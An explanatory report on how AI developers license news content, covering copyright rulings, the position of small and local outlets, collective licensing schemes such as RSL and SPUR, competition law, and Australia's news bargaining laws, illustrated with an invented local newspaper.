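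In *Bartz*, a case book authors brought against Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It also gives authors no say in how Claude describes their books and no right to have errors fixed.

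The case also shows that a developer can win on training and still owe a large sum for how it acquired the material. The news publishers make a similar claim. According to PPC Land's account of their brief, OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from a research consortium whose licence allowed only non-commercial uses. If the court found this copying unlawful, OpenAI could owe damages for it even if training in general did not require a licence.

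### European courts

European Union law has no general fair use defence. A 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for **text and data mining** (analysis by computer) unless the owner has opted out. For material online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. A publisher that opts out properly therefore has a clearer right to refuse this copying than an American publisher does. Without a valid opt-out, it may have no permission to sell, because the copying is already allowed.

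The form of the opt-out can decide a case. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer whose picture had been copied to help build LAION, a dataset for training image models. The website's terms prohibited automated copying in ordinary language, but the court was not satisfied that software could have read and acted on them in 2021. Courts may accept such notices more readily as software gets better at reading ordinary sentences.

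Courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It won only a narrow trademark claim over generated images that bore its watermark.

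A week later, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in a case about ChatGPT and the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, because ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple prompts, and that the text and data mining exception didn't cover those copies. It held OpenAI, rather than the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the outputs. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so they are easier for a model to memorise than a local news story.

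*Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, is a more direct test for news publishers. A publisher sued after Google's chatbot summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether such an answer communicates the publisher's work to the public, and whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user asks for it. Both questions concern permission to use the article, so a publisher could win on both without gaining any right to a correct summary. The Munich court treated these issues separately when it upheld the copyright claims over the song lyrics but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed altered versions to the songwriters.

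## What happens to small, local and minority-language outlets?

Few small outlets have their own contract with an AI developer, so most have no say in how an assistant treats their reporting. It is less clear whether they also lose readers because of larger publishers' deals.

### Who has a deal

In February 2025, the AI partnership tracker *Platforms and Publishers* (2025) listed 100 deals covering 704 news brands. For comparison, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) used Wikipedia and Wikidata to match 9,761 news websites with 3,540 owners, about 77% of which had only one outlet. The number of small owners is probably higher, since many local papers have no Wikipedia entry.

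The publishers that sign with OpenAI are mostly large and American. A June 2026 list by Tobitt names 17 news and magazine publishers with OpenAI deals. Ten are American, three are British, and the others are Axel Springer, Le Monde, Spain's Prisa and Norway's Schibsted. None is a small independent outlet. Local newspapers are usually covered by a parent company's deal, as the San Francisco Chronicle is by Hearst's. Perplexity has gone beyond the largest publishers, signing the nonprofit Texas Tribune and Lee Enterprises, a chain of local papers.

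Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. There are exceptions, since OpenAI has three partners in Britain and had none in some other countries. In January 2025, Indian publishers complained to a Delhi court that OpenAI had partners elsewhere but not in India. No Danish outlet had a deal with OpenAI by early 2026 either, but Denmark's whole news industry negotiates as one body, so the size of individual publishers doesn't explain the lack of a deal.

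The best figures on language are for citations rather than deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that 88.7% of AI citations to licensed publishers went to English-language publications, 73% went to North American ones, and 69% went to five media groups. A few heavily cited American websites could produce these percentages even if many licensees published in other languages, and the study has no similar breakdown of the deals.

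Brookings describes local, ethnic, indigenous and non-English outlets as "effectively absent" from the licensing market. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) and Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* make much the same claim, but all three rely on a single report based on more than 35 interviews and consultations. "Non-English" is too broad, since Le Monde, Prisa and Folha have deals, and the description better fits outlets that serve small language communities. California alone has roughly 300 ethnic media outlets reporting in at least 36 languages other than English, according to the UCR Center for Social Innovation, and none of them appears among OpenAI's partners on Tobitt's list.

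Some small publishers license their work through an intermediary, and counts of individual deals miss these licences. Factiva, a business database owned by Dow Jones, has AI licensing agreements covering nearly 4,000 sources in 29 languages. The royalties come from AI systems that companies use internally, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. A local paper could therefore earn some money from AI without an agreement covering ChatGPT's answers.

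### Negotiating costs more than it earns

A contract takes lawyers' time even when the fee is small. Poynter (2024) predicted that AI companies would pay large outlets a few million dollars a year, but small outlets and those in poorer countries only about $20,000. In a hypothetical example, the Eastport Courier is offered that $20,000 a year, and a national publisher is offered $3 million a year, the middle of the $1–5 million range that OpenAI was reportedly offering in 2024. Both want a two-year contract and pay their lawyers $400 an hour.

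| | Courier, negotiated terms | Courier, developer's standard terms | National publisher, negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee over two years | $40,000 | $40,000 | $6 million |
| Lawyers' hours | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Legal cost | $24,000 | $4,000 | $240,000 |
| Legal cost as a share of the fee | 60% | 10% | 4% |

The national publisher can buy ten times as much legal advice and still spend a far smaller share of its fee. Even with a fee of $60,000 a year, the Courier would spend 20% of it on negotiation. With a fee of $20,000 a year, negotiating its own terms would cost an extra $20,000, a full year's income from the deal. The Courier would probably sign the standard contract, which would contain a correction duty only if the developer had chosen to include one.

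Developers face the same problem when they license from many small outlets. Paying 5,000 outlets $20,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about twice what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp. If each contract also took 60 hours of the developer's legal time at the same rate, legal costs would add $120 million. *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) argues that deals are possible only with large, concentrated rightsholders and so can't supply all the text that leading models need for training. The argument is weaker for retrieval, because a developer needs only the outlets that cover what its users ask about.

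### A small archive, and no threat to sue

The Courier's archive is also worth little to a developer on its own. If it holds 50,000 articles of 500 words and the developer trains on ten trillion words, the Courier supplies 0.00025% of the text, too little for anyone to notice if it were missing. A developer could say this to every local paper, even if their archives together improved the model considerably. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) observes that large content holders dominate the market, while developers often overlook smaller players' data or scrape it without paying.

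A newspaper in a minority language may hold a large part of all the professionally edited text in that language. That would make its archive harder to replace, but an AI developer has fewer potential customers who speak the language.

For current events, a developer can often use agency copy instead. David Buttle, a media consultant, told the Reuters Institute that AI systems fed by newswires will probably meet much of the demand for straightforward reporting. If AP picked up the story about lead in Eastport's schools, a developer with an AP licence would need the Courier less. But AP is unlikely to cover an ordinary school board meeting in Eastport.

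A developer also has little reason to pay the Courier to avoid a lawsuit, because a small outlet poses little legal risk. Regional newspapers have sued, but usually with a large owner behind them. In November 2025, nine papers owned or managed by a subsidiary of Alden Global Capital, an investment firm, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $10 billion in total, Tobitt reports. An independent paper would have to find its own lawyers. In the US it generally can't claim statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before it registered its articles with the Copyright Office. If it never registered them, it would have to register before suing and then prove its actual loss, which might be less than the cost of the case.

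### Do licensed publishers displace others?

ChatGPT cites OpenAI's licensees more often than other publishers, and an answer has room for only a few sources. According to OtterlyAI and PressRanger, the licensees accounted for 17.3% of the news pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 but 22.8% of its news citations. If their share of citations had matched their share of pages, other publishers would have received 82.7% of the citations instead of 77.2%. By this rough estimate, other publishers received about 7% fewer citations than they otherwise would have.

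The licensees' fame explains some of their advantage, so this calculation doesn't measure what the deals caused. It also leaves out any effect the deals may have on which pages ChatGPT cites at all, and it doesn't show whether the loss falls on local papers or on large unlicensed ones.

Carragher measured whether AI citations are concentrated among fewer outlets than web traffic is, using a standard index that adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. If four outlets have 25% each, the index is 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. Across seven AI systems, citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic. The increase was greatest in countries where traffic was less concentrated.

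Carragher did not test the effect of licensing, and concentration can arise without it. In the IPPR test of British news questions, a single news brand received on average 34% of each tool's citations to journalism. On Perplexity that brand was the BBC, which had threatened to sue the company and blocks its crawler. Ordinary search engines also favoured a small number of popular outlets before any of these deals, according to research reviewed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*. ChatGPT cited some large outlets rarely or not at all, including the Telegraph (4% of answers), the Sun (1%) and the Daily Mail (none).

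### Can a small outlet afford to block crawlers?

Large publishers have gained bargaining power by blocking AI crawlers, but they may lose readers by doing so. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared newspapers that blocked the crawlers with others that had not yet blocked them or never did. Weekly visits to large publishers fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. A separate panel that records only human browsing showed a similar but less certain fall, so the missing visits were probably not just bots. Zhao and Berman think the main reason is that fewer people saw the newspapers' names in AI answers.

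The estimated effect on smaller publishers was also negative, but too imprecise to rely on. The data end in May 2024, when Google had not yet launched AI Overviews and far fewer people used assistants to search, so the effect today could be larger or smaller.

Suppose the Courier gets 100,000 visits a month and earns $20 in advertising per thousand. A 7% fall would cost it $140 a month, or $1,680 a year, not counting lost subscriptions. Blocking would be worthwhile if it gave the paper even a one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 annual fee. But a developer may not notice the Courier is missing, and then the paper would lose the visits and get no fee.

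Some crawlers also ignore the block. Open Markets Institute reports that the rate at which AI bots bypassed voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. The BBC can credibly threaten to sue over this, but the Courier can't. According to Tobitt, as of January 2026 publishers couldn't keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews without affecting their visibility in search.

### Predictions about pluralism

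The larger fears about small outlets are still forecasts. IPPR warns that if licensed publications appear more prominently, AI companies risk "locking out smaller and local news providers". *The future of news*, a 2024 UK House of Lords committee report, predicts that small outlets without deals may struggle to earn money or reach readers, while some large ones may come to depend on a handful of AI firms. Publishers, who know their business well but also have an interest in alarming regulators, expect traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years.

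Carragher makes the most specific prediction, which is that if Google's AI Overviews handled all searches, the concentration of US news traffic would rise several times as much as it does after closely regulated media mergers. This assumes that readers follow the citations, and Carragher leaves the question of whether they do to later research.

When a developer chooses "high-quality" partners, it decides which outlets get money and perhaps prominence. A newspaper's readers or a regulator might choose differently. Even reasonable criteria, such as an established brand, a large archive and a reliable feed, would exclude most community newspapers, however accurate they are.

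The choice of publishers can also broaden the range of sources. Carragher found that AI systems favoured a country's state-controlled media when users asked questions in that country's language. A contract with an independent newspaper there could give the assistant an alternative, particularly if the newspaper had blocked the AI company's crawler. Signing only the largest publisher in such a country might instead narrow the range.

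AI may help some neglected communities even if their newspapers get no licensing deal. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* warns that local outlets could become nearly invisible, but it also lists benefits such as better access for people who don't speak English and for places with little local coverage. The parent in Eastport would benefit from a translated answer about the school's water if it were correct.

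### Reasons the harm may be smaller

AI assistants can cite unlicensed outlets often. The personal finance site NerdWallet and its German counterpart Finanztip each received more citations in June 2026 than all but two licensed publishers, according to OtterlyAI and PressRanger. In 15 of the 16 US industries they examined, specialist and trade publications received more citations than mainstream news outlets, and publishers with deals accounted for only 17.2% of those specialist citations. This is good evidence that developers don't confine their assistants to sources they pay for. It is weaker evidence about local news, because a report on one town's water interests far fewer people than a guide to car insurance.

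Local reporting has an advantage because it may be the only source. Langer, an interviewee, told The European that AI companies want what they can't get from the open web, including court records, council minutes and regional language. Langer thinks this favours local newsrooms that have prepared their archives for sale, but says the market "does not yet exist for most of the industry".

Most of the known deals are not exclusive, so OpenAI's contract with a national newspaper probably doesn't prevent it from signing the Courier as well. But OpenAI would have to want a second supplier, and the trade writer Pachal thinks the big individual agreements are slowing down (*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, 2026). Scott Purcell, who co-founded the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, calls these big deals outliers in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing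 industry* (2026).

Small outlets could also benefit from lawsuits that others pay for. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) describes a brief filed in November 2026, in which local publishers, unions and advocacy organisations argued that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism. A ruling that developers need permission would apply to the Courier's articles as much as to the New York Times's. The Courier would still have to enforce the ruling itself, unless it could join a class action like the one that won book authors about $3,000 per title from Anthropic.

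### Grants instead of licences

AI companies have given some local newsrooms money without licensing their work. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to give the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds local news, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for its software. Within five months the charity had awarded 13 grants of between $25,000 and $200,000 through the partnership, according to CJR. Even the smallest grant was more than the annual licence fee that Poynter predicted for a small outlet.

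In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft pledged up to $10 million in cash and credits to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism. The programme helps regional newspapers such as the Seattle Times hire specialists to develop AI tools. OpenAI has also worked with WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, on a training programme for more than 100 newsrooms in Europe, Asia and Latin America.

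These programmes can reach outlets that would never get a licence, and some recipients may find the tools more useful than a small fee. But none is publicly known to give a newsroom the right to be paid when an assistant uses its articles, to be credited, or to have errors corrected. A $25,000 grant to build a searchable archive of council minutes, for example, would give the Courier no more power to change Friday's answer about Hillside School.

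Grants may also make newsrooms reluctant to criticise their donors. MediaJustice's *Media Capture Report* (2026) argues that newsrooms dependent on technology companies' money are less likely to investigate those companies, and that the pressure is greatest on outlets serving communities of colour, which have fewer other sources of income. MediaJustice is an advocacy group, and the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the stories a newsroom decided not to pursue.

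OpenAI's funding for local news can also go to a small paper's competitors. One of the four newsrooms it paid Axios to open is in Boulder, Colorado, where the existing newspaper, the Daily Camera, is one of the nine regional papers suing OpenAI. Digiday reports that under the same deal, ChatGPT uses Axios's journalism with attribution and links.

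## Can collective licences and shared standards set general rules?

A newspaper too small to get its own contract can still offer its work through a collective licence, which a single body negotiates and administers for many publishers. If the main AI developers all signed the same licence, its terms on credit or corrections would in effect become general rules. None of the largest developers is publicly known to have signed a collective licence for its AI assistant.

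### How a collective licence works

The model for collective licensing comes from music. Copyright Clearance Center's *Creating Solutions* (2021) credits ASCAP, a society of songwriters and music publishers, with the first major collective licence in the US. ASCAP sold it to bars, radio stations and other businesses that needed the right to perform music, so a bar owner could buy one licence instead of tracking down the composer of every song. The Center sells similar licences for text, and in *Texaco* the court counted the market for its photocopying licences against the oil company.

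A collective licence for news has four stages:

1. Publishers give a common body a mandate to license their articles.
2. The body negotiates one fee and one set of terms with each AI developer.
3. Somebody measures how much the developer uses each publisher's work.
4. The body keeps enough to cover its costs and divides the rest.

The mandate that publishers give a collective can be loose. According to the Reuters Institute, a publisher can join the collective run by Really Simple Licensing (RSL) through a file on its own website. The publisher can later withdraw individual articles or opt out of the licence with a particular developer. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that members pay no dues and can join one month and leave the next.

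Collectives can estimate use from samples. IFPI's *Standard Distribution Principles* (2021), guidance from the record industry's trade body, allows sampling when complete data on what radio stations play is too expensive to collect, provided the method is transparent and the chosen stations reflect actual use as closely as possible. A news collective could likewise examine a random sample of AI answers.

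### Dividing half the revenue

In an invented example, an AI search company earns $2,000 in a month from ads beside answers about the water in Eastport's schools, and pays half to publishers. It uses three publishers' articles 1,000 times, sometimes to display a quotation with credit to the source and sometimes only to check a fact in the background.

| Publisher | Displayed quotations | Fact checks | Payment if all uses count equally | Payment if a fact check counts for a quarter |
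|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastport Courier | 100 | 400 | $500 | $320 |
| Regional newspaper | 300 | 100 | $400 | $520 |
| News agency | 100 | 0 | $100 | $160 |

If all uses count equally, each earns $1. If a fact check counts for a quarter of a quotation, the 1,000 uses count as 625 units worth $1.60 each. The Courier then has 200 units, 100 from quotations and 100 from fact checks, and receives $320. That is 36% less than under equal counting, even though the company used its articles more than anyone else's. If a collective also kept 10% for its costs, the Courier would receive $288.

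Deck reports that the collective that licensed Yahoo has a rule of this kind, though the weight of one quarter is invented. The rule makes some sense, because a displayed extract can replace a visit to the newspaper's site. But an assistant would discover that Hillside's water is fine by checking, so the publisher earns less from a use that can prevent errors. The regional newspaper could even earn its $520 from an uncorrected rewrite of the Courier's story, because payment under this formula doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

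The weights probably matter more to publishers than to Yahoo. Yahoo's fee depends on revenue, according to Guaglione's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (2026), so crediting a source should change how publishers share the money without raising the fee.

### Which AI companies have joined?

| Scheme | How it licenses news | Known AI participants |
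|---|---|---|
| News/Media Alliance and ProRata | Optional licence for the Alliance's members | ProRata |
| News/Media Alliance and Bria | Template contract that each member signs separately | Bria |
| RSL standard | Terms that publishers post on their own websites | No large developer |
| Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective | One blanket licence | Yahoo |
| DPCMO | One negotiator for almost all Danish news | ProRata; Google and Microsoft for search snippets only |
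| Microsoft's marketplace | Publishers sell content for each use | Microsoft, with Yahoo being added |

The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, offers its members a voluntary licence with the start-up ProRata, according to its *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025). ProRata builds a search box that publishers put on their own websites. Its software estimates how much each publisher contributed to an answer and divides half of the advertising revenue in proportion, even when the reader asked the question on another publisher's site. The Reuters Institute reported that more than 150 titles used the search box, but Rob Kelly knew of no payments to publishers.

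The Alliance's agreement with Bria, another AI start-up, works differently. The Alliance negotiates the legal terms, but "members contract individually with Bria", the Alliance's chief executive, Danielle Coffey, told Digiday. Coffey argues that this template spares both sides numerous meetings. A template could also put the same correction duty into hundreds of contracts at once, though neither of the Alliance's agreements is publicly known to contain such a duty.

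### Terms posted on a website

According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, publishers using the RSL standard can allow free use, require attribution, or charge by subscription, per crawl, or each time an AI system uses their work in an answer.

The attribution option comes closest to a general rule about credit. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) quotes the option's text, which permits free reuse "provided that" the user gives visible credit and a working link. This wording could matter in court because a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that "provided that" created a condition in a free public licence for model-railway software. Users who ignored that licence's requirement to credit the authors could therefore infringe copyright. However, a developer whose copying is fair use doesn't need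 the licence and could ignore the condition.

Digiday points out that these standards have no real enforcement and work only if AI companies honour them. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many publishers, have agreed to use RSL to check crawlers. They could block a crawler that has no licence, but they couldn't make an assistant credit an article it had already obtained.

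Supporting the standard also does not give the collective a mandate. RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, reports more than 1,500 supporters, but these include Cloudflare and standards bodies as well as publishers.

### Yahoo signs the collective licence

The RSL Collective is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective. It launched its licence in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to Schwartz's *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (2026). Yahoo is paying for content in Scout, an AI answer engine it launched in January as a website and app, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026).

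Yahoo's agreement is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would sign. Yahoo publishes news itself and was one of RSL's first supporters, so it may benefit from collective licensing as a seller as well as a buyer.

Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, argues that charging a percentage of revenue lets start-ups join cheaply and pay more as they grow. Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a consultancy, that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate is based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is known to have joined.

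### Denmark's united front

Danish publishers have gone further than most with collective licensing. Their collective body, DPCMO, dates from 2021 and represents almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. According to the Reuters Institute, it has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets in search results, although it still disputes the price with Google. It also licensed ProRata to create a Danish chatbot.

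DPCMO has no licence with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that neither OpenAI nor Gemini disputed having trained on Danish articles, "but they will not pay for it". DPCMO sought mediation or arbitration with several technology companies, including OpenAI, but many chose not to take part. In February 2026 it announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn.

DPCMO alleges that OpenAI trained on its members' articles until at least the summer of 2024 and gave the members no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023. Because the EU's data mining rule relies on opt-outs, DPCMO can argue that publishers' silence before they had a way to opt out was not permission. OpenAI could reply that publishers were free to post a general notice to all crawlers.

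DPCMO has mostly stopped publishers from undercutting one another, but that hasn't been enough to make OpenAI pay. Meanwhile, DPCMO's members have gone without the fees that OpenAI pays elsewhere in Europe.

### Marketplaces run by the buyers

A marketplace run by a technology company has a buyer from the start. Publishers including AP, Condé Nast and Vox Media helped Microsoft design its marketplace by advising on pricing, governance and usage data, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream*. Amazon is also trying a marketplace, Madhav Chinnappa told the Reuters Institute.

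Microsoft could set general rules more easily than a publishers' collective could, because it runs both the marketplace and the assistant that would have to follow them. If its standard terms required Copilot to act on corrections, even the smallest seller would benefit. No such term is publicly known, and a company that writes the terms can usually change them. Brookings warns that the prices, commissions and governance norms now taking shape will be hard to change later.

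### What SPUR asks for

SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) develops common standards that publishers can write into their own contracts, but it doesn't sell licences. Tobitt reports that the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched it in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including Agence France-Presse and the New York Times, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Owen's *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (2026) notes that the Daily Mail's owner took a seat on the board in November, alongside AP.

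With so many important sellers in one group, SPUR is the strongest candidate to turn contract terms into general rules. The main term it has developed so far concerns reporting. In October 2026 it released a standard for telemetry, meaning automatic reports from an AI system about what it does with an article. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* describes the five events in the draft:

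- the system retrieves the article;
- it uses the article as evidence for an answer;
- it credits or links to the article;
- it displays part of the article;
- the user engages with the answer, for example by clicking a link.

When the parent in Eastport asked about the schools on Friday, the Courier would know from these reports almost at once, without waiting for a complaint, that an assistant was using and crediting its story. But each report covers only what happened, when it happened and which article was involved. The Courier could learn that the assistant had cited it, but not that the answer said "most of the town's schools".

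Developers have to report only if they agree to. The SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, a preview published before the October release, explains that the standard cannot itself require a minimum level of reporting from an AI system, but a licence can. The publisher would make reporting a condition of the licence and choose where the developer sends the reports. Under *MDY v. Blizzard*, a US court might still treat missing reports as an ordinary breach of contract rather than copyright infringement, because copyright doesn't cover reporting.

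The preview contains no duty to credit a publisher, to summarise an article accurately or to act on a correction. It calls for developers to record citations, which gives useful evidence to a publisher whose contract already promises citations. SPUR's founders list attribution, transparency and trust among their concerns in an open letter reproduced by InPublishing, but those concerns have not yet become contract terms on attribution or accuracy.

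News/Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* objects to AI systems that attribute false information to publishers, and says that the companies behind them "should cooperate to ensure accountability" for outputs. The principles state what publishers want and do not bind any developer.

A shared standard would be a cheap way to add a correction duty. Developers send SPUR's reports to publishers, and publishers would only need to send correction notices back with the same article's details. The developer in the earlier example has a good reason to refuse one small newspaper if it needs a $15,000 system to process the Courier's corrections. If 500 newspapers used the same format and one such system could handle all their corrections, it would cost $30 per newspaper.

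No large AI developer is publicly known to have agreed to send SPUR's reports. Microsoft attended an event where SPUR sought comments on the draft. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the coalition has invited major technology companies to advise it. Some licensing start-ups, including TollBit, have told SPUR that they plan to adopt the standard. SPUR's members remain free to make private deals, so even they may sign contracts that don't use the standard.

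### When a licence did control an industry

Private licences have set rules for an entire product before. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the copy protection on DVDs, and any company that wanted its players to show Hollywood films had to sign it. *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) recounts that this let the studios dictate how the players worked. As a result, many players would not play discs bought in another part of the world, so the licence determined what buyers could watch even though they had never signed it.

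A DVD player that couldn't play Hollywood films would have been hard to sell, but an AI assistant without licensed news is still useful because it can draw on unlicensed websites, and copyright doesn't protect facts. SPUR's terms could have a similar effect only if developers badly needed its members' journalism and couldn't easily avoid the licence. AP's live vote counts may meet both conditions, but most reports of a press conference do not.

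### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids competitors, such as newspapers, from agreeing on prices, but collective licences can still be lawful. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the television network CBS argued that thousands of composers were fixing prices by selling blanket licences through ASCAP and a similar body, BMI. The US Supreme Court held that the licences were not automatically illegal, because they gave buyers immediate access to a huge catalogue that no composer could offer alone, and composers could still license their work to CBS directly. Lower courts therefore had to weigh the licences' benefits against any harm to competition.

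The Internet Licensing Collective is similar in that membership is voluntary and publishers can make their own deals. But *CBS* doesn't guarantee that a court would approve the collective. ASCAP itself operates under a court decree, first issued in 1941, and a judge can set its fees if it and a buyer can't agree.

A joint refusal to deal is riskier. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was automatically illegal, despite accepting that the old fees were low. If American publishers agreed to block OpenAI's crawler until it paid a set rate, OpenAI could argue that their boycott was illegal for the same reason. Digiday describes SPUR's approach as publishers acting together on both blocking and standards, so the legal risk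 would depend on the details of any agreement to block.

SPUR will not set prices, according to Press Gazette's *UK news giants form Nato for news group to defend against AI*. Competition law may be one reason, though SPUR also wants to suit publishers that already have contracts. A common format for reports or corrections is probably easier to defend under competition law than a common price, because it makes licences cheaper to operate and still lets publishers compete on fees. European law also restricts agreements between competitors, but it permits collecting societies, which a 2014 directive regulates.

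### Publishers who leave for a private deal

Letting members make private deals helps a collective comply with competition law but weakens its bargaining power. Suppose five newspapers cover the same county and together ask a developer for $50,000 each, or $250,000 in total. If the developer needs only one of them, it can offer $80,000 to whichever leaves the group first. That paper gets $30,000 more than it would have under the group deal, the developer saves $170,000, and the other four papers get nothing.

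Many publishers already take part in shared schemes while signing their own deals with AI companies. Davies reports that Condé Nast, which helped design Microsoft's marketplace, has also signed a multi-year deal with Meta. The New York Times belongs to SPUR and sells to Amazon. Veseling reports that John Boyden, RSL's head of partnerships, encourages members to leave if they can get a better offer. This freedom makes it easy to recruit publishers. But if developers sign private contracts with the publishers they want most, they have less reason to buy the collective licence for the rest.

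SPUR is less vulnerable to such departures, because a publisher can make a private deal and still insist on the standard reporting clause. But the clause would probably be one of the easier things for a publisher to give up in return for a higher fee.

### Disputed measurements

Publishers can count some uses without the developer's help. According to OpenAttribution, a project that makes tracking tools, a newspaper's server records when a known AI crawler fetches a page. The newspaper can't see whether the AI assistant then cited the page or what the user did next. The server's count may also be incomplete if the developer gets the article through another company's crawler.

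The developer can count far more than publishers can, but it also has to pay, so it has a reason to undercount. SPUR's reports would give publishers more of this data. However, the developer's own software would produce those reports, so publishers would need audit rights to confirm that nothing was missing.

Complete records wouldn't show how much each article contributed. If an assistant reads the Courier's report and four rewrites of it, software that compares wording could divide the credit five ways, even though the Courier supplied all the information. A rule that favoured the original publisher would be fairer, but someone would have to trace where each story began. ProRata makes such judgements with its own attribution technology, and a small newspaper would struggle to challenge the result.

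### Developers that don't need to sign

A collective licence saves a developer from negotiating with thousands of publishers, but only if the developer would otherwise have negotiated. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, has acknowledged that getting an article can be easier than licensing it. According to Abu-Fadel, a company can use free credits from services such as Exa or Parallel to obtain the material quickly, while negotiating permission takes much longer. Some SPUR members are therefore testing their own websites' defences against scrapers and plan to publish a version of the results.

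Publishers are also seeking help from governments. Rijo (2026), in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*, reports that in October 2026 seven publisher groups asked the EU and Canada to act on AI search summaries at a summit in Montreal, and that SPUR's reporting standard gained backing as part of the campaign. A law could require reports even from developers that never sign a licence.

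## What do laws that require payment or bargaining achieve?

A publishers' group such as DPCMO can sue OpenAI but can't make it negotiate. A legislature can require negotiation, and governments have passed or proposed three kinds of law on payment for news or training data. A **bargaining code** pushes platforms to agree on payments with news publishers. A **compulsory licence** lets developers use protected work without permission but makes them pay for it. An **opt-out system** lets developers copy a work unless its owner objects, usually with some duty to disclose what they copied.

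Most of the evidence comes from Australia and Canada, whose laws target search engines and social media, so it is only indirect evidence of how AI developers would respond to similar laws.

### Australia's first law worked as a threat

Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, the Treasurer can designate a platform, which must then bargain with registered news businesses. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator has to pick one side's final offer, which gives both a reason to make a moderate offer. Google and Meta signed private contracts to avoid designation, and no Treasurer had designated either by the time the first deals expired.

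B&T's *Google signs new bargaining code deals* puts the total value of Google's contracts at about A$130 million and Meta's at about A$70 million. Google says it signed deals with more than 80 news businesses. Former competition regulator Rod Sims puts all payments under the code at about A$1 billion in a Guardian article, copied by QOSHE as *Labor's news levy for tech giants is much needed* (2026).

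Meta declined to renew in 2024. The code applied only to platforms that carried news, so a platform could avoid it by dropping news, as Meta had already done in Canada. Google renewed, but some of its new contracts let it cancel after a year, and some publishers accepted much lower fees, according to Capital Brief's *Google strikes cut-price deals with publishers amid regulatory delays*.

The government then spent 20 months preparing a stronger law. Capital Brief's *Australian publishers on edge as Meta strikes AI news deals* reports that during that time Meta signed AI deals with CNN, Fox News and others but refused to discuss deals in Australia until the new rules were final. The prospect of a law can therefore delay payments as well as encourage them.

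### Australia's second law is a levy with a discount

Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on August 20, 2026, and it took effect a week later, according to the Australian tax office's page *News bargaining incentive*. It applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

A corporate group must pay the levy if it runs a search service with more than 10 million monthly Australian users or a social media service with more than 5 million, and earns over A$250 million from advertising on those services in Australia. The levy is 2.75% of that revenue, whether or not the group carries news. The government expects it to cover Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn.

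A group can reduce the charge by paying publishers directly, provided it pays at least eight news groups. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), each dollar paid counts as A$1.50, or as A$2 if the publisher's turnover is below about A$50 million. The table shows the choices for an invented platform with A$2 billion in relevant revenue.

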